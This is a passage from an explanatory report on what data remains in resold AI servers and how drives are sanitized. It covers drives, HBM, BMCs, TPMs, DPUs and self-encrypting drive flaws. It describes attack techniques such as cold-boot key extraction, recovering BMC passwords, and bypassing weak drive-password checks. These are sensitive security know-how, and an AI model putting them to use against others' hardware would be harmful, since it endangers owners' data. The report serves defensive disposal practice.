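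Credentials end up in files because programs need them to reach shared storage, code repositories and other services. Engineers may put them in configuration files, scripts or container images, and a server's command history can contain passwords that somebody typed. Security tools can also create such files. NVIDIA's tool for locking DGX data drives lets an administrator supply the drive passwords in a plain text file, which NVIDIA's example puts in the server's temporary folder. The tool's export command writes all the drive keys to a file in the same folder.

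That folder is normally on the boot drives, which the tool cannot lock. If an administrator forgot to delete the file and the owner sold the server with all its drives, the buyer would receive the locked drives and their passwords. However, many systems empty the folder at each restart, so the file might already be gone.

### One drive from a striped set

A buyer often gets a single drive instead of a whole server. The DGX H100 stripes large files across its eight data drives. The standard Linux tool, which NVIDIA's instructions use, writes 512 KB pieces to the drives in turn by default. One drive would therefore hold one of every eight pieces, or about 14 GB of a 109 GB training shard and 125 GB of a 1 TB model, and nobody could run the model from that drive alone.

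Text survives striping much better. A 512 KB piece can hold more than 80,000 consecutive words, so one drive could contain long readable passages from a dataset or log, unless the owner compressed or encrypted the files. Password files and short configuration files usually fit within one piece and may be complete. They might be hard to find because the list of file names is also spread over the drives. Operators stripe drives for speed, so any protection is incidental and disappears if the same buyer gets all eight drives.

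Some drives hold complete files, however large. The server in *Breaking the Ice* used mirroring for the volume that stored its models, so one of its drives could contain a whole model. Each of the DGX H100's mirrored boot drives holds less than 2 TB, but would contain every log, container image and credential file on the system. Someone trying to get into the owner's other machines could find a boot drive more useful than a data drive with twice the capacity.

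### Why storage servers may matter more

The largest collections of data are on separate storage servers. Meta's storage system for training Llama 3 had 240 petabytes on 7,500 SSD servers, or 32 TB per server, according to its 2024 report, an early public example. The run used about 16,000 GPUs, which would fill 2,000 eight-GPU servers. A buyer who looked only at the GPU servers would have missed most of the data.

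Storage clusters near the GPUs can hold another copy. NVIDIA (2026) tested AIStore, an open-source storage system, with simulated checkpoints of a one-trillion-parameter model. Twelve storage servers, each with twelve NVMe drives, accepted data at 133 GiB a second, fast enough to save 14 TB in under two minutes. AIStore is normally a cache between the GPUs and a company's permanent cloud storage, and NVIDIA uses it this way for some of its own work. An owner who deletes a dataset from the permanent store might overlook the copy in the cache.

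Storage servers also collect data from many jobs and users over long periods. Users' data may stay there much longer than the 24 hours allowed for a prompt cache. OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Anthropic keeps data from batch jobs for 29 days. Neither company says which machines hold this data, but shared storage is the most likely place for records that must survive the loss of a single server.

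A single storage drive can be less revealing than this suggests. IBM Research (2025) describes a file system for AI clusters that stripes data across all the disks, so one disk would hold only small pieces of many files. The risk is greatest when someone buys the whole system or a large part of it. Owners also know that storage servers contain data, so they probably erase them more carefully than a GPU server with a forgotten cache.

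### Ranking the server roles

The ranking below is an inference from how the software works. It assumes that the owner erased nothing and that the buyer can read the drives.

| Rank | What the buyer gets | Likely contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A complete shared storage system | Finished models, full checkpoints, datasets and user records from many jobs |
| 2 | An inference server with local model files and a disk cache | A whole model or a large part of one, and recent prompts in recoverable form |
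| 3 | A management server | Credentials, user names and job logs, which may give access to other systems |
| 4 | A training server that saves checkpoints locally | An unusable fraction of a model, with some training data and code |
| 5 | A training server that saves only to shared storage | Cached training data, code and logs |
| 6 | A GPU server sold without its drives | None of these files |

Management servers rank third because the owner can revoke the credentials stored on them. If the owner forgets, a buyer could use those credentials to get into the storage system at the top of the table. The order also depends on the model and the data. A company that runs an openly published model loses nothing when a buyer finds the weights, but its users' prompts are still private. Selling a training server that held a hospital's fine-tuning data could do more harm than selling an inference server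 with a model that anyone can download.

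## What stays in accelerators, controllers and network parts after power-off

A GPU server sold without its drives has no model files or datasets, but it still contains a dozen or more small memories. Most hold only firmware, but a few can hold passwords or keys that may give access to systems the owner never sold.

### HBM without power

HBM is stacked DRAM, the same kind of memory as a server's main memory. It stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory controller refreshes it, normally every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells can hold their charge much longer than that, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023), so data briefly remains after power is cut. In a cold-boot attack, someone with physical access copies what remains before it fades.

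The best-known measurements of how long memory keeps data after power-off come from *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008), which tested memory from six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal operating temperatures, the memory that faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took about 35. Newer memory tended to fade sooner. Cooling greatly slowed the loss. At −50 °C, fewer than 1% of bits had typically decayed after ten minutes, and one module kept in liquid nitrogen lost only 0.17% in an hour.

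A server that spends one day on a truck is without power for about 2,500 times as long as the slowest of those modules took to lose its contents. The data could last longer only if someone cooled the memory before cutting the power and kept it cold, as in a raid on a running machine rather than a sale.

There appears to be no published cold-boot test of HBM. The closest evidence is in *Temperature Estimation of HBM2 Channels with Tail Distribution of Retention Errors*, for which Kwon, Wen and colleagues (2022) heated an HBM2 stack to 70 °C and refreshed it less and less often. The first errors appeared when refreshes were half a second apart, and at about two seconds fewer than 0.003% of bits were wrong. The power stayed on throughout, so the experiment does not show how quickly HBM loses data when unplugged. The results do suggest that HBM behaves like other DRAM, which would mean it keeps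 data for seconds or perhaps minutes without power at ordinary temperatures.

HBM should also be harder to attack than main memory. In the strongest attack that Halderman and colleagues describe, the attacker moves the memory modules to another computer. HBM shares a package with the GPU, so a buyer cannot simply unplug it. Halderman and colleagues also found that servers with error-correcting memory tended to clear it at startup, because the error checks need a known starting state. The H100's HBM has error correction too, so the GPU probably also clears it at startup.

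*Chypothermia* (2026) describes a newer attack that reads data from an extremely cold chip by physical measurement, so the attacker doesn't need to run code on it. But the data must still be on the chip when cooling starts, and a GPU bought from a reseller will have lost it long before then.

### Leaks that need a running chip

Several well-known findings about leftover GPU data concern machines that stay switched on. Older GPUs did not erase a program's memory when it ended, so the next program could read the data it left behind. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) reports that resetting the GPU did not remove this data, but a hard reboot did.

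LeftoverLocals, a later flaw of the same kind, let Sorensen and Khlaaf (*LeftoverLocals*, 2024) spy on a chatbot. It affects local memory, a small, fast working area inside the GPU. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, this area holds about 5.5 MB in total, but programs constantly refill it, so an attacker who repeatedly read the leftovers could collect about 181 MB while a 7-billion-parameter model answered one question. That was enough to reconstruct the answer closely if the attacker could also download the model.

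LeftoverLocals required the attacker to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, while the victim was using it. Someone who buys the GPU later can't use the attack, because local memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The vulnerability therefore matters to companies that share GPUs among customers, but has almost no bearing on resale. It affected AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and some Imagination chips. NVIDIA confirmed that its GPUs were not affected.

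Cloud providers also rent out field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rewire with a configuration file, as accelerators for special tasks. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) found that data in the DRAM attached to one research cloud's FPGAs stayed readable after the cloud assigned the board to another user, and that rewiring the chip did not clear this memory. According to the paper, Amazon's FPGA service does clear the attached DRAM between users.

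These findings would matter if a lender handed over a cluster that was still running. Unplugging every machine once, for several minutes, would remove that risk.

### Traces that survive in the transistors

Data can leak from an FPGA through transistor wear, which, unlike stored charge, remains after the chip is wiped. A transistor that holds the same value for a long time becomes very slightly slower, and the change differs between a 0 and a 1. Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) showed in *Pentimento* that a later user of an FPGA could measure these delays and work out what the earlier user's circuits had held.

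Drewes and colleagues held random values on 64 wires of a new board for 200 hours in an oven at 60 °C. The timing of the shortest wires shifted by one to two picoseconds (trillionths of a second). On Amazon's cloud boards, which may have been up to four years old, the shift for the shortest wires was at most 0.2 picoseconds. The measurements were noisier, but the researchers could still tell 0s from 1s. They also simulated a victim who held a 64-bit value for 200 hours and an attacker who then measured the board for 25 hours.

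The attacker needs the same physical board, which a buyer of used equipment would have, but must also know exactly where the earlier design kept its secrets, and those secrets must have stayed unchanged for days. The traces also fade. In the oven test, wires that had held a 1 recovered within 30 to 50 hours after the researchers reversed the values, while wires that had held a 0 took more than 200. A board in a warehouse might recover at a different rate, but weeks of storage and shipping should still weaken the traces.

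A cryptographic key in an FPGA is therefore a conceivable target, since it is short and may never change. A model in a GPU is a much less likely target because values on the GPU's internal wires change constantly during a job, and a buyer cannot rewire the GPU to build the timing sensors that Drewes and colleagues used.

It is harder to say whether HBM keeps traces of data after power-off, because an inference server may hold the same weights in the same memory cells for weeks. Halderman and colleagues cite Peter Gutmann, who warned that memory can also suffer burn-in and advised against leaving a key in one place for more than several minutes. Nobody appears to have recovered data from HBM this way. The Pentimento tests involved 64 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion, so recovering a model would require a very different technique.

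### GPU firmware, InfoROM and missing volatility statements

An accelerator board does have some non-volatile memory. NVIDIA's product brief for the PCIe version of the H100 lists an 8-megabit chip for the video BIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. That is one megabyte, or a millionth of the space the one-trillion-parameter model would need at 8 bits per weight. Administrators can update the firmware, but NVIDIA's data-center GPUs check that it carries the company's signature, so this chip is not ordinary storage.

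NVIDIA boards have another small non-volatile store, the InfoROM, which holds the board's identity, including its serial number, along with some settings and a history of memory errors. Its size does not seem to be public. An administrator can change certain settings, such as whether error correction is on, but users have no normal way to save files there. The serial number may reveal who first bought the board if the seller, NVIDIA or a previous owner has a matching record. The error history helps a buyer judge the board's condition, but neither it nor the serial number reveals anything about the model that ran on the board.

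Owners who need proof of this ask manufacturers for a statement of volatility like Dell's. In *Statement or Letter of Volatility*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a customer requested one for six consumer and workstation graphics cards. The customer asked what data each memory holds, whether users can access it, and how to erase it.

NVIDIA publishes certificates of volatility for some products. The one for the Jetson Thor, a small computer for robots, lists 128 GB of main memory and gives "Power off" as the way to clear it. NVIDIA does not appear to publish one for the A100, H100 or later data-center GPUs, though large customers may receive one privately. Without a certificate, the owner of a retired H100 has to rely on general knowledge about DRAM and scattered product documents, which may not satisfy an auditor even though the actual risk is low.

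### What Dell's statement covers

Dell's volatility statement for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server with four A100 GPUs, lists memories in places that few people would think to check, including power supplies, the boards that hold expansion cards, and the optional front display. Nearly all of these memories contain firmware or manufacturing records, and many hold only a few kilobytes.

A 16-byte memory space holds the BIOS password, which protects the server's startup settings. Dell counts this memory as non-volatile because a small battery on the motherboard keeps it powered. The password gives access only to this server's settings, unless the owner also used it elsewhere.

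The server can also contain an internal USB key, a general-purpose flash drive inside the case. Its capacity varies, and the operating system can write to it like any other drive. An administrator might store a recovery system or installation files on it, including passwords. A technician who removes all the drives from the front of the server could easily leave it behind.

If the power fails, the optional H745 storage controller saves cached data to its 8 GB of backup flash, which the main processors cannot access. Once power returns, such a controller normally finishes writing the data to the drives, so the flash is most likely to hold something useful if the server lost power suddenly and never restarted with its drives attached. It could then contain a few gigabytes of whatever the server was saving, such as part of a log, dataset or checkpoint. NVMe drives do not use this controller,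 so a server with only NVMe drives would not leave data there.

The statement does not cover the GPUs that make the XE8545 an AI server, their HBM or their firmware. It also omits add-in network cards, which could include a DPU. Dell explains that it leaves out options that are not soldered to the motherboard and provides information about them separately. The statement also gives no instructions for clearing the memories it lists, although Dell's equivalent document for the PowerEdge XR12 server has a column for such instructions.

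### Passwords in the BMC

Dell's description of the BMC's flash does not mention passwords, but the BMC must store its administrator accounts somewhere. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports that a BMC's firmware, settings and accounts sit on flash that the main server never writes. Replacing every drive and reinstalling the operating system does not affect them.

The way BMCs store passwords makes this worse. Well-designed systems keep only a one-way hash, which can confirm a password but cannot easily reveal it. But IPMI, a common protocol for remote server management, requires the BMC to use the original password to calculate its reply when someone logs in. Moore explains that every BMC that supports IPMI accounts must therefore store their passwords in a recoverable form. Manufacturers encrypt them, but the BMC also needs the decryption key. Depending on the manufacturer, that key may work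 on only one board or on every board that uses the same firmware.

Recovering the password of a resold server's BMC is a risk mainly because the former owner may have used the same password on hundreds of other servers, which is convenient in a large cluster. The buyer would still need to reach those servers' BMCs, which operators normally put on a private management network. However, Moore's scan found 83,659 BMCs that were reachable over the public internet. A BMC may also store credentials for the company's central login service or the private key for its own web page, and these could matter more than the local password.

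A 2018 experiment on IBM's cloud service, SoftLayer, showed that a reset can miss some of this data. The security company Eclypsium rented a physical server there to test a problem it later named Cloudborne. The researchers changed one harmless bit in the BMC's firmware, added a BMC user account, and returned the server. They then rented servers until they got the same machine back, which they identified by its serial number.

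Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) reports that IBM's reset removed the extra account from the baseboard management controller (BMC), but left the altered firmware and the logs in place and did not change the BMC's root password. A new customer could learn something from the logs about what the previous one had done.

IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. IBM appeared to be fixing it by the time of publication. The Register (2019) pointed out that Eclypsium sells firmware security products, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. The findings are specific and easy to understand, but they describe one type of server at one provider, and IBM has had years to improve its process since.

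Cloudborne applies to resale more directly than LeftoverLocals or Pentimento, because BMC flash keeps its contents through shipping. A buyer could receive the old logs and passwords, as Eclypsium did. A previous user could also leave malicious firmware for the buyer, and updating the firmware might not remove it. Moore describes iLOBleed, malicious BMC software reported in 2021 that faked firmware updates while staying in place.

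### Keys in the TPM

Dell gives the TPM's capacity as 128 bytes, enough for four 256-bit encryption keys. A TPM may protect the key to the server's encrypted drives, which is useless to a buyer who does not have the drives. It may also protect a key that identifies the server to the owner's network. That key could let a resold machine pass as one of the owner's, but only if the machine could connect to that network and the owner had forgotten to remove it from the list of trusted devices.

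Cold-boot attacks become relevant again when a server's drives and TPM leave together. Halderman and colleagues found that BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, was sometimes less secure with a TPM than without one. In BitLocker's basic mode, the computer got the key from the TPM and unlocked the disk by itself at startup. An attacker could therefore turn on a computer that had been off for days and extract the key from its memory without knowing any password.

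The same weakness could affect an AI server that unlocks its drives automatically, because the drive key returns to memory each time the server starts. Halderman and colleagues tested computers of that period, but newer processors can encrypt main memory, which makes the attack harder. The owner can avoid the problem by clearing the TPM before the sale, as long as no other copy of the key leaves with the server.

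### Credentials in DPUs and switches

A DPU is more likely than a TPM to hold credentials that work on other systems. Depending on how the operator set it up, the BlueField-3's drive might contain passwords for shared storage, keys for encrypted connections, or keys that let administrators log in to other machines. A BlueField-3 also has its own BMC, with a separate password. Because the card looks like an ordinary network card, a reseller could test and sell it without realizing that it contains a drive.

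These credentials are useful to a buyer only if the buyer can reach the systems they open. A password for storage on a private network is useless without access to that network, which a VPN key could provide. An access token for a company's cloud storage account may work from anywhere. A DPU that connected to outside services is therefore a greater concern than one that only moved traffic between machines in the same room. In either case, the owner can cancel the credentials if somebody knows they were on the card.

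A switch's drive usually holds fewer kinds of data. Its configuration may include administrator passwords, normally as hashes, and the shared secret that the switch uses to check logins against a central server. If the owner uses the same shared secret for every switch, one unwiped switch exposes the secret for all of them. An intruder who gets into the network can also use the configuration to find the storage and management systems.

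### Why NVIDIA lets customers keep broken parts

Customers usually exchange a part that fails under warranty for a replacement, but a customer with secret data may not be able to send the broken part back. A failed drive can still contain readable data, and the fault may prevent the owner from erasing it or checking that the erasure worked. Some organizations also forbid any component that has handled secret data from leaving their premises, whatever kind of memory it contains.

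NVIDIA's *Media Retention Service Programs Datasheet* (2018) describes two paid services for such customers, both covering the DGX-1, an early AI server. One let customers keep defective parts that they would otherwise have to return for replacement. They could buy it only with the server or when renewing their support contract, so they had to plan for disposal before a part failed.

The other service let customers who upgraded a DGX-1 from P100 to V100 accelerators keep the whole tray of old GPUs "due to security and media retention concerns". NVIDIA says it offered both services because sensitive data may remain in the components' system memory.

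The datasheet is good evidence that some customers worried enough about data left on GPUs to pay for the service, but weak evidence that GPUs keep that data or have leaked it. The P100 uses HBM, which is volatile, and the datasheet does not identify any non-volatile memory on the tray that would hold a model or user data. It also reports no leak or recovery test. NVIDIA was selling the service to customers whose rules did not allow them to return the parts, and it did not need to establish whether those rules were technically necessary.

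The service may prevent data from leaking through the warranty process, but the customer must then store the broken drives and old GPUs and eventually destroy or sell them, perhaps after the people who bought the service have left.

### Capacities and clearing methods

The clearing methods below are mostly general practice, because Dell's XE8545 statement gives none and NVIDIA publishes no volatility statement for its data-center GPUs. The capacities are examples from the products described above.

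| Part | Capacity | Possible contents after power-off | Way of clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 80 GB per H100 | None after days without power | Unplug the server |
| GPU firmware chip | 1 MB on the H100 PCIe | Firmware | Reinstall signed firmware if its condition is in doubt |
| InfoROM | Not public | Serial number, settings, error history | No public method for erasing everything; reset changeable settings |
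| Main memory | Up to 256 GB per module in the XE8545 | None after days without power | Unplug the server |
| BIOS password memory | 16 bytes | BIOS password | Remove the password in the BIOS settings |
| BMC flash | 8 GB | Accounts, recoverable passwords, settings, logs | Factory reset, delete logs, reinstall firmware, then check the result |
| TPM | 128 bytes | Drive keys, machine identity keys | Clear it from the BIOS, or remove and destroy a plug-in module |
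| Storage controller backup flash | 8 GB | Unfinished writes after a power failure | Restart with the drives attached, then use the maker's cache-clearing function |
| Internal USB key | Varies | Any file an administrator saved | Remove it, then erase or destroy it |
| DPU drive | 128 GB on the BlueField-3 | Operating system, logs, storage and login credentials | Erase the drive, reinstall its software and reset the card's own BMC |
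| Switch drive | 16 GB or 160 GB | Network layout, password hashes, shared secrets | Use the maker's wipe command and replace shared secrets |

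## How drives are erased and how erasure fails

An owner who sells a server with its drives has to make every copy of the data on them unreadable. The older erasing tools were designed for magnetic hard disks. Flash drives are harder to erase because they keep copies of data that the server cannot access.

### Why old copies remain on flash

A flash drive writes data in small units called pages, but it can erase only whole blocks of pages. *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) describes blocks that typically contain 64 to 256 pages. Changing one page in place would require erasing the whole block, so the drive writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates an internal map that links the server's addresses to physical locations. The old version stays on the chip until the drive erases its block for reuse. Until then, the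 server has no address through which to read or overwrite it.

When a file is overwritten, a hard disk normally writes the new data in the same place as the old, whereas a flash drive writes it somewhere else. Deleting a file does even less than overwriting it, because the operating system mainly removes the file from its list of files. It may also notify the drive that the space is free, but the drive's firmware controls when that space is erased.

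Flash drives also contain more storage than their advertised capacity, which gives them room to move data around and replace worn blocks. Wei and colleagues found 6% to 25% extra storage in the drives they tested. If the same range applied to a 3.84 TB data drive in a DGX H100, the server would be unable to access between 230 and 960 GB. They also wrote 1,000 small files to one drive, took it apart, and found up to 16 old copies of some files. Their equipment for reading the chips cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

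Wei and colleagues tested erasing methods by filling drives with a recognizable pattern, applying a method, and searching the chips for what was left. Ordinary deletion left between 4% and 91% of a file's contents on the solid-state drives. Methods that overwrite a single file were also unreliable, and one left 76% of the contents in its worst trial. Overwriting all the free space 100 times left at least 79% of the deleted files on the drive they tested. An owner who wants to remove one checkpoint before a sale therefore has to sanitize the whole drive.

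Overwriting the whole drive worked better. Two passes usually removed everything, but on one drive about 1 GB, or 1% of the data, was still there after 20 passes.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used guide to sanitization, SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published in September 2025, was the first revision since 2014. Their public draft, released that July, distinguishes three levels of sanitization by the recovery efforts each should defeat.

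| Level | What the owner does | Recovery it should defeat | Drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites every address the server can reach, or resets the device | Simple attempts through the drive's normal connection | Usable |
| Purge | Usually runs the drive's own sanitize command, which may overwrite, erase blocks or destroy the key | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Usually usable |
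| Destroy | Burns, melts or breaks up the drive | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Unusable |

Clearing a flash drive can leave data in its spare blocks. Chandramouli and Hibbard accept this risk for moderately sensitive data if the owner knowingly takes it. They advise against overwriting a disk many times with different patterns, an old practice that adds very little protection, and recommend purging or destroying the disk instead. A drive that has held secret weights or users' conversations should need at least a purge.

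Revision 2 leaves most technical detail to other standards. According to NIST's announcement of the *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the new edition keeps its advice on cryptographic erase but otherwise refers readers to IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard that their own organization has approved. IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out techniques for each type of storage and connection (Hatfield, *IEEE 2883 Standard*, 2022).

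IEEE 2883 was meant to set firm requirements. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, argued that a claim of compliance means nothing if the standard contains no mandatory rules. Similarly, a seller who advertises drives "wiped to NIST 800-88" tells a buyer little, since even a simple overwrite can count as clearing. It would be more useful to state the sanitization level and the technique. IEEE (2025) has since published a companion document on choosing among the methods.

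Experts differ on how much checking an owner should do after erasing a drive. Jetico's *IEEE 2883-2022 Standard for Sanitizing Storage Explained* describes checking at least 5% of the drive's addresses after a clear and all of them after a purge, and adds that cryptographic erase may be impossible to verify. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it enough to confirm that the tool finished without errors, unless the organization requires more. Jetico sells erasing software, which gives it a reason to favor thorough checks, but reading back a sample takes little effort and would expose a drive that had ignored the command. Neither check reaches the spare blocks, which only a laboratory that takes the drive apart can examine.

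### Erase commands built into the drive

A drive's firmware can access every block, including those hidden from the server, so a command that runs inside the drive can erase the old copies too. But the owner has to trust that the manufacturer wrote the firmware correctly.

Wei and colleagues tested built-in erase commands on 12 flash drives, eight of which reported supporting the standard command of the time. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not tell whether the command had worked. Of the other seven, four erased their data reliably. Two erased only the first address unless their firmware had recently restarted, but they reported the failure. The last drive reported success even though all its data was intact and a computer could still open its file system.

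Tests on twelve drives from 2011 or earlier cannot establish a failure rate for the NVMe drives in AI servers, which use a different set of commands. The result still shows that a drive's own report that it was erased is weak evidence. In this case, anyone who plugged the drive back in would have noticed the problem.

Independent testing would help, but it has developed slowly. In 2024, the IEEE group was still exploring a program to certify that devices sanitize correctly (Suhler, 2024, *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution*).

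### How self-encrypting drives protect data

A self-encrypting drive has a circuit that encrypts everything written to the flash and decrypts everything read from it. The drive creates its own key and normally never reveals it to the server. *Self-encrypting deception* (Meijer and van Gastel, 2019) explains that the encryption runs even if the owner never sets a password. Without a password, the drive decrypts its contents for whoever plugs it in.

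A password should protect the key. In a sound design, the drive stores the key only in encrypted form and needs the password to decrypt it. The owner can change the password without rewriting terabytes of data, because only the encrypted key changes.

A cryptographic erase destroys the drive's data key and usually creates a new one. This takes less than a second, compared with hours for overwriting a large drive. The old data remains on the flash, including in the spare blocks, but nobody can decrypt it. A copy of the owner's password is then useless, because the key it protected is gone. Discarding only the password gives much weaker protection, because anyone with a copy of it can still unlock the drive.

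Erasing a drive by destroying its encryption key is fast but difficult to verify. Wei and colleagues pointed out that anyone who takes the drive apart afterwards will find only encrypted data, whether or not the firmware destroyed the key. They thought it too optimistic to assume that manufacturers who had made mistakes with ordinary erase commands would handle the keys correctly.

### Drives whose passwords did not protect the key

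Meijer and van Gastel found serious mistakes in how drives protected these keys. They studied the firmware of drives that three manufacturers sold between 2014 and 2018, when those companies made about 60% of all solid-state drives. They assumed an attacker who has a switched-off drive and no password, as a buyer would.

Of nine products or product families, five were rated as compromised and one as probably compromised. Protection on two others depended on the settings, and one was probably safe. In the worst cases, the password had no cryptographic link to the data key. The firmware compared the password with a stored value and released the key if they matched, so someone who could alter that check could unlock the drive with any password.

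Flash remapping caused another problem in the Samsung 840 EVO. When the owner first set a password, the drive wrote a protected copy of the key to a new location and could leave the unprotected copy behind. Samsung told the researchers that models from the 850 EVO onward kept the key at a fixed location.

The study covered consumer drives, including two portable ones, and only one model used NVMe, so it is weak evidence about the data drives in a DGX H100. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of security flaws, listed Western Digital's products as affected. It also published a statement from Seagate that its enterprise self-encrypting drives had certified protection against these threats.

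The flaws matter most when an owner relies on a drive's password lock instead of erasing the drive before selling it. If the drive has actually replaced its data key, a buyer who gets past the password check should find nothing readable. The main exception would be a copy of the old key that survives elsewhere on the flash.

Meijer and van Gastel traced the flaws partly to complicated standards that gave manufacturers no guidance on linking passwords to encryption keys. The compliance tests checked only how a drive responded to commands, so a drive with worthless encryption could pass. The researchers recommended adding software encryption, which outsiders can inspect more easily.

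### L.O.C.K. and other changes since 2019

Manufacturers released or promised firmware updates for the drives they still supported. Microsoft changed its disk encryption software, BitLocker, which had not encrypted data itself when the drive had built-in encryption. In a preview version of Windows 10 released after the findings became public, BitLocker no longer relied on the drive's encryption by default.

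Newer designs move the keys out of the drive's ordinary firmware. Under a standard called Key Per I/O, the server sends the drive its data keys each time it starts. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ*, the drive never saves these keys and loses them as soon as the power goes off. A drive removed from its server would therefore hold encrypted data but not the keys to decrypt it. The owner still has to protect the system that supplies the keys.

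The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data centers, published a more ambitious design, L.O.C.K., which Google and Microsoft have committed to using in their storage products. Cloud providers generally destroy old drives because they do not trust cryptographic erase, according to OCP (2025), which cites Meijer and van Gastel's work as the reason for this distrust.

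L.O.C.K. adds a separate component, the key management block, to the drive. Only this block can read the data keys and load them into the encryption circuit. The drive's firmware can send commands to use or remove a key but cannot read it. A firmware flaw like those Meijer and van Gastel found would therefore not reveal the key.

Every data key also depends on two further keys, and destroying either one makes all the data unreadable. The drive stores one in flash and derives the other from a random number held in fuses, which are chip elements that change permanently when written. Flash remapping cannot leave an old copy of a number held in fuses, so erasing it should defeat even an attacker who takes the chip apart. After a cryptographic erase, the component reports whether the two keys are gone, which gives the owner something to check.

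The owner can also require an access key from outside the drive, such as one held on a remote server, before the data becomes readable. The remote server encrypts the key before sending it to the drive, so the machine containing the drive can't read it. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) covers a similar arrangement, in which several parties must authorize the use of a data key. Either approach could keep a resold server from unlocking its own drives.

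OCP assumes attackers as capable as a national government, including ones who can run their own firmware on a stolen drive. Owners still have to trust that each manufacturer has built L.O.C.K. into its drives properly, so OCP expects an outside review of every product. L.O.C.K. also needs new hardware, and OCP released version 1.0 in September 2025, so the drives in AI servers now coming up for resale almost certainly lack it.

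### Physical destruction

Physically destroying a drive works even if its electronics have failed, and the owner can see the result, which is impossible with cryptographic erase. The destruction method must also work on flash memory if the drive uses it.

Degaussing, which exposes a device to a strong magnetic field, erases hard disks but not flash chips, because flash does not store data magnetically. Wei and colleagues put seven flash chips through a degausser that the National Security Agency had evaluated for hard disks, and all the data survived. A company that degausses mixed pallets of drives could therefore leave the flash drives readable.

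Bending a drive or drilling a hole through it can leave some of its chips whole. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend avoiding shredders and pulverizers for all but the least sensitive data, because newer devices hold more data per fragment and contain harder materials. Suhler lists only disintegrating, incinerating and melting as destruction techniques under IEEE 2883.

To verify destruction, someone inspects the remains. If the pieces are larger than the organization allows, the job has failed, even if the machine finished normally. A photograph of shredded scrap does not show which drives were destroyed, so the owner also needs a list of their serial numbers.

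### NVIDIA's procedure for the DGX H100

The *Security* section of NVIDIA's manual for the DGX H100 and H200 describes how to erase the server's drives. The operator starts the server from an installation image, opens a command line, lists the NVMe drives, and runs `nvme format -s1` on each one. This can erase the boot drives too, because the server isn't running from them.

NVIDIA calls its erase procedure more secure than deleting files or reformatting the drives, but does not explain the `-s1` setting it uses. In the NVMe standard, this setting requests a "user data erase", which must erase all user data by a method the manufacturer chooses. A drive that encrypts everything may just replace its key. NVIDIA's procedure does not use NVMe's separate sanitize command, which covers the drive's caches and spare areas and resumes after a power failure.

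The NIST draft associates purging with dedicated sanitize commands, but NVIDIA's steps use a format command. An owner who follows those steps and wants to record the erasure as a purge should ask the drive's manufacturer what the format command does on that model.

The procedure ends with the erase command. A complete DGX H100 has ten drives, so the operator must run the command ten times and notice if a drive is missing from the list. NVIDIA gives no steps for reading the drives back, recording their serial numbers or handling a drive that returns an error, and it does not mention an erasure certificate. NVIDIA's *Security* chapter for the newer DGX B200 repeats this procedure.

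NVIDIA's tool for managing self-encrypting drives can also erase a DGX's data drives, but an owner who relies on it alone would leave the boot drives unerased. NVIDIA warns that the tool's erase command destroys all data, and says it unlocks the drives, turns off locking and removes the striped volume. The command presumably also replaces the data keys, but NVIDIA does not confirm this. An owner who has lost the passwords can still destroy the data with a factory reset, but someone has to read a code from the label on each drive in person.

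Dell's *PowerEdge* support article describes a server-retirement menu that can cryptographically erase a server's drives and log when the job starts and finishes. The log is evidence that someone ran the erasure, but it cannot show that every drive destroyed its encryption key, because the server depends on what the drives report.

### Dead drives, lost drives and careless certificates

A drive whose controller has failed cannot receive an erase command, but its flash chips may still hold everything, so the owner usually has to destroy it. Destruction is unnecessary if the owner encrypted the drive from the start and stored the keys elsewhere, because a buyer could not decrypt the chips. A failed erasure is harder to notice on a partly broken drive, which may seem to work and complete the erasure even though its firmware cannot reach some damaged areas.

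Other drives are missed because the owner has no record of them. A hypothetical cluster of 1,200 servers with ten drives each contains 12,000 drives. If 60 went missing during repairs, an owner who recorded drives only at sanitization could hold valid certificates for the other 11,940 and not notice the loss. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording each drive when it enters the organization, when it leaves the machine that used it, and when it arrives for sanitization.

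Encryption can also fail to protect data when the keys are sold with the drive. NVIDIA recommends storing drive passwords in the server's TPM so that they survive an operating system reinstall. An owner who reinstalls the system before a sale, assuming this removes the passwords, could give the buyer both the locked drives and the passwords to them. Software encryption carries a similar risk because it often keeps its keys in files on the drive it protects.

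If software encryption is turned on after a drive has already stored data, the drive's spare blocks may still hold unencrypted copies, and destroying the key does not erase them. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise against relying on cryptographic erase if sensitive data reached the device before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether it did.

Certificates can hide any of these failures. According to the NIST draft, a full certificate should list the drive's serial number, the level, technique, tool and method of verification, and the person who checked the result. But someone can fill in all of this from a spreadsheet without touching a drive. Even an honest certificate may describe a method that could not have worked, such as degaussing a flash drive. An owner who hires an ITAD firm to erase thousands of drives could pick a few at random, read them back and compare their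 serial numbers with the certificates.

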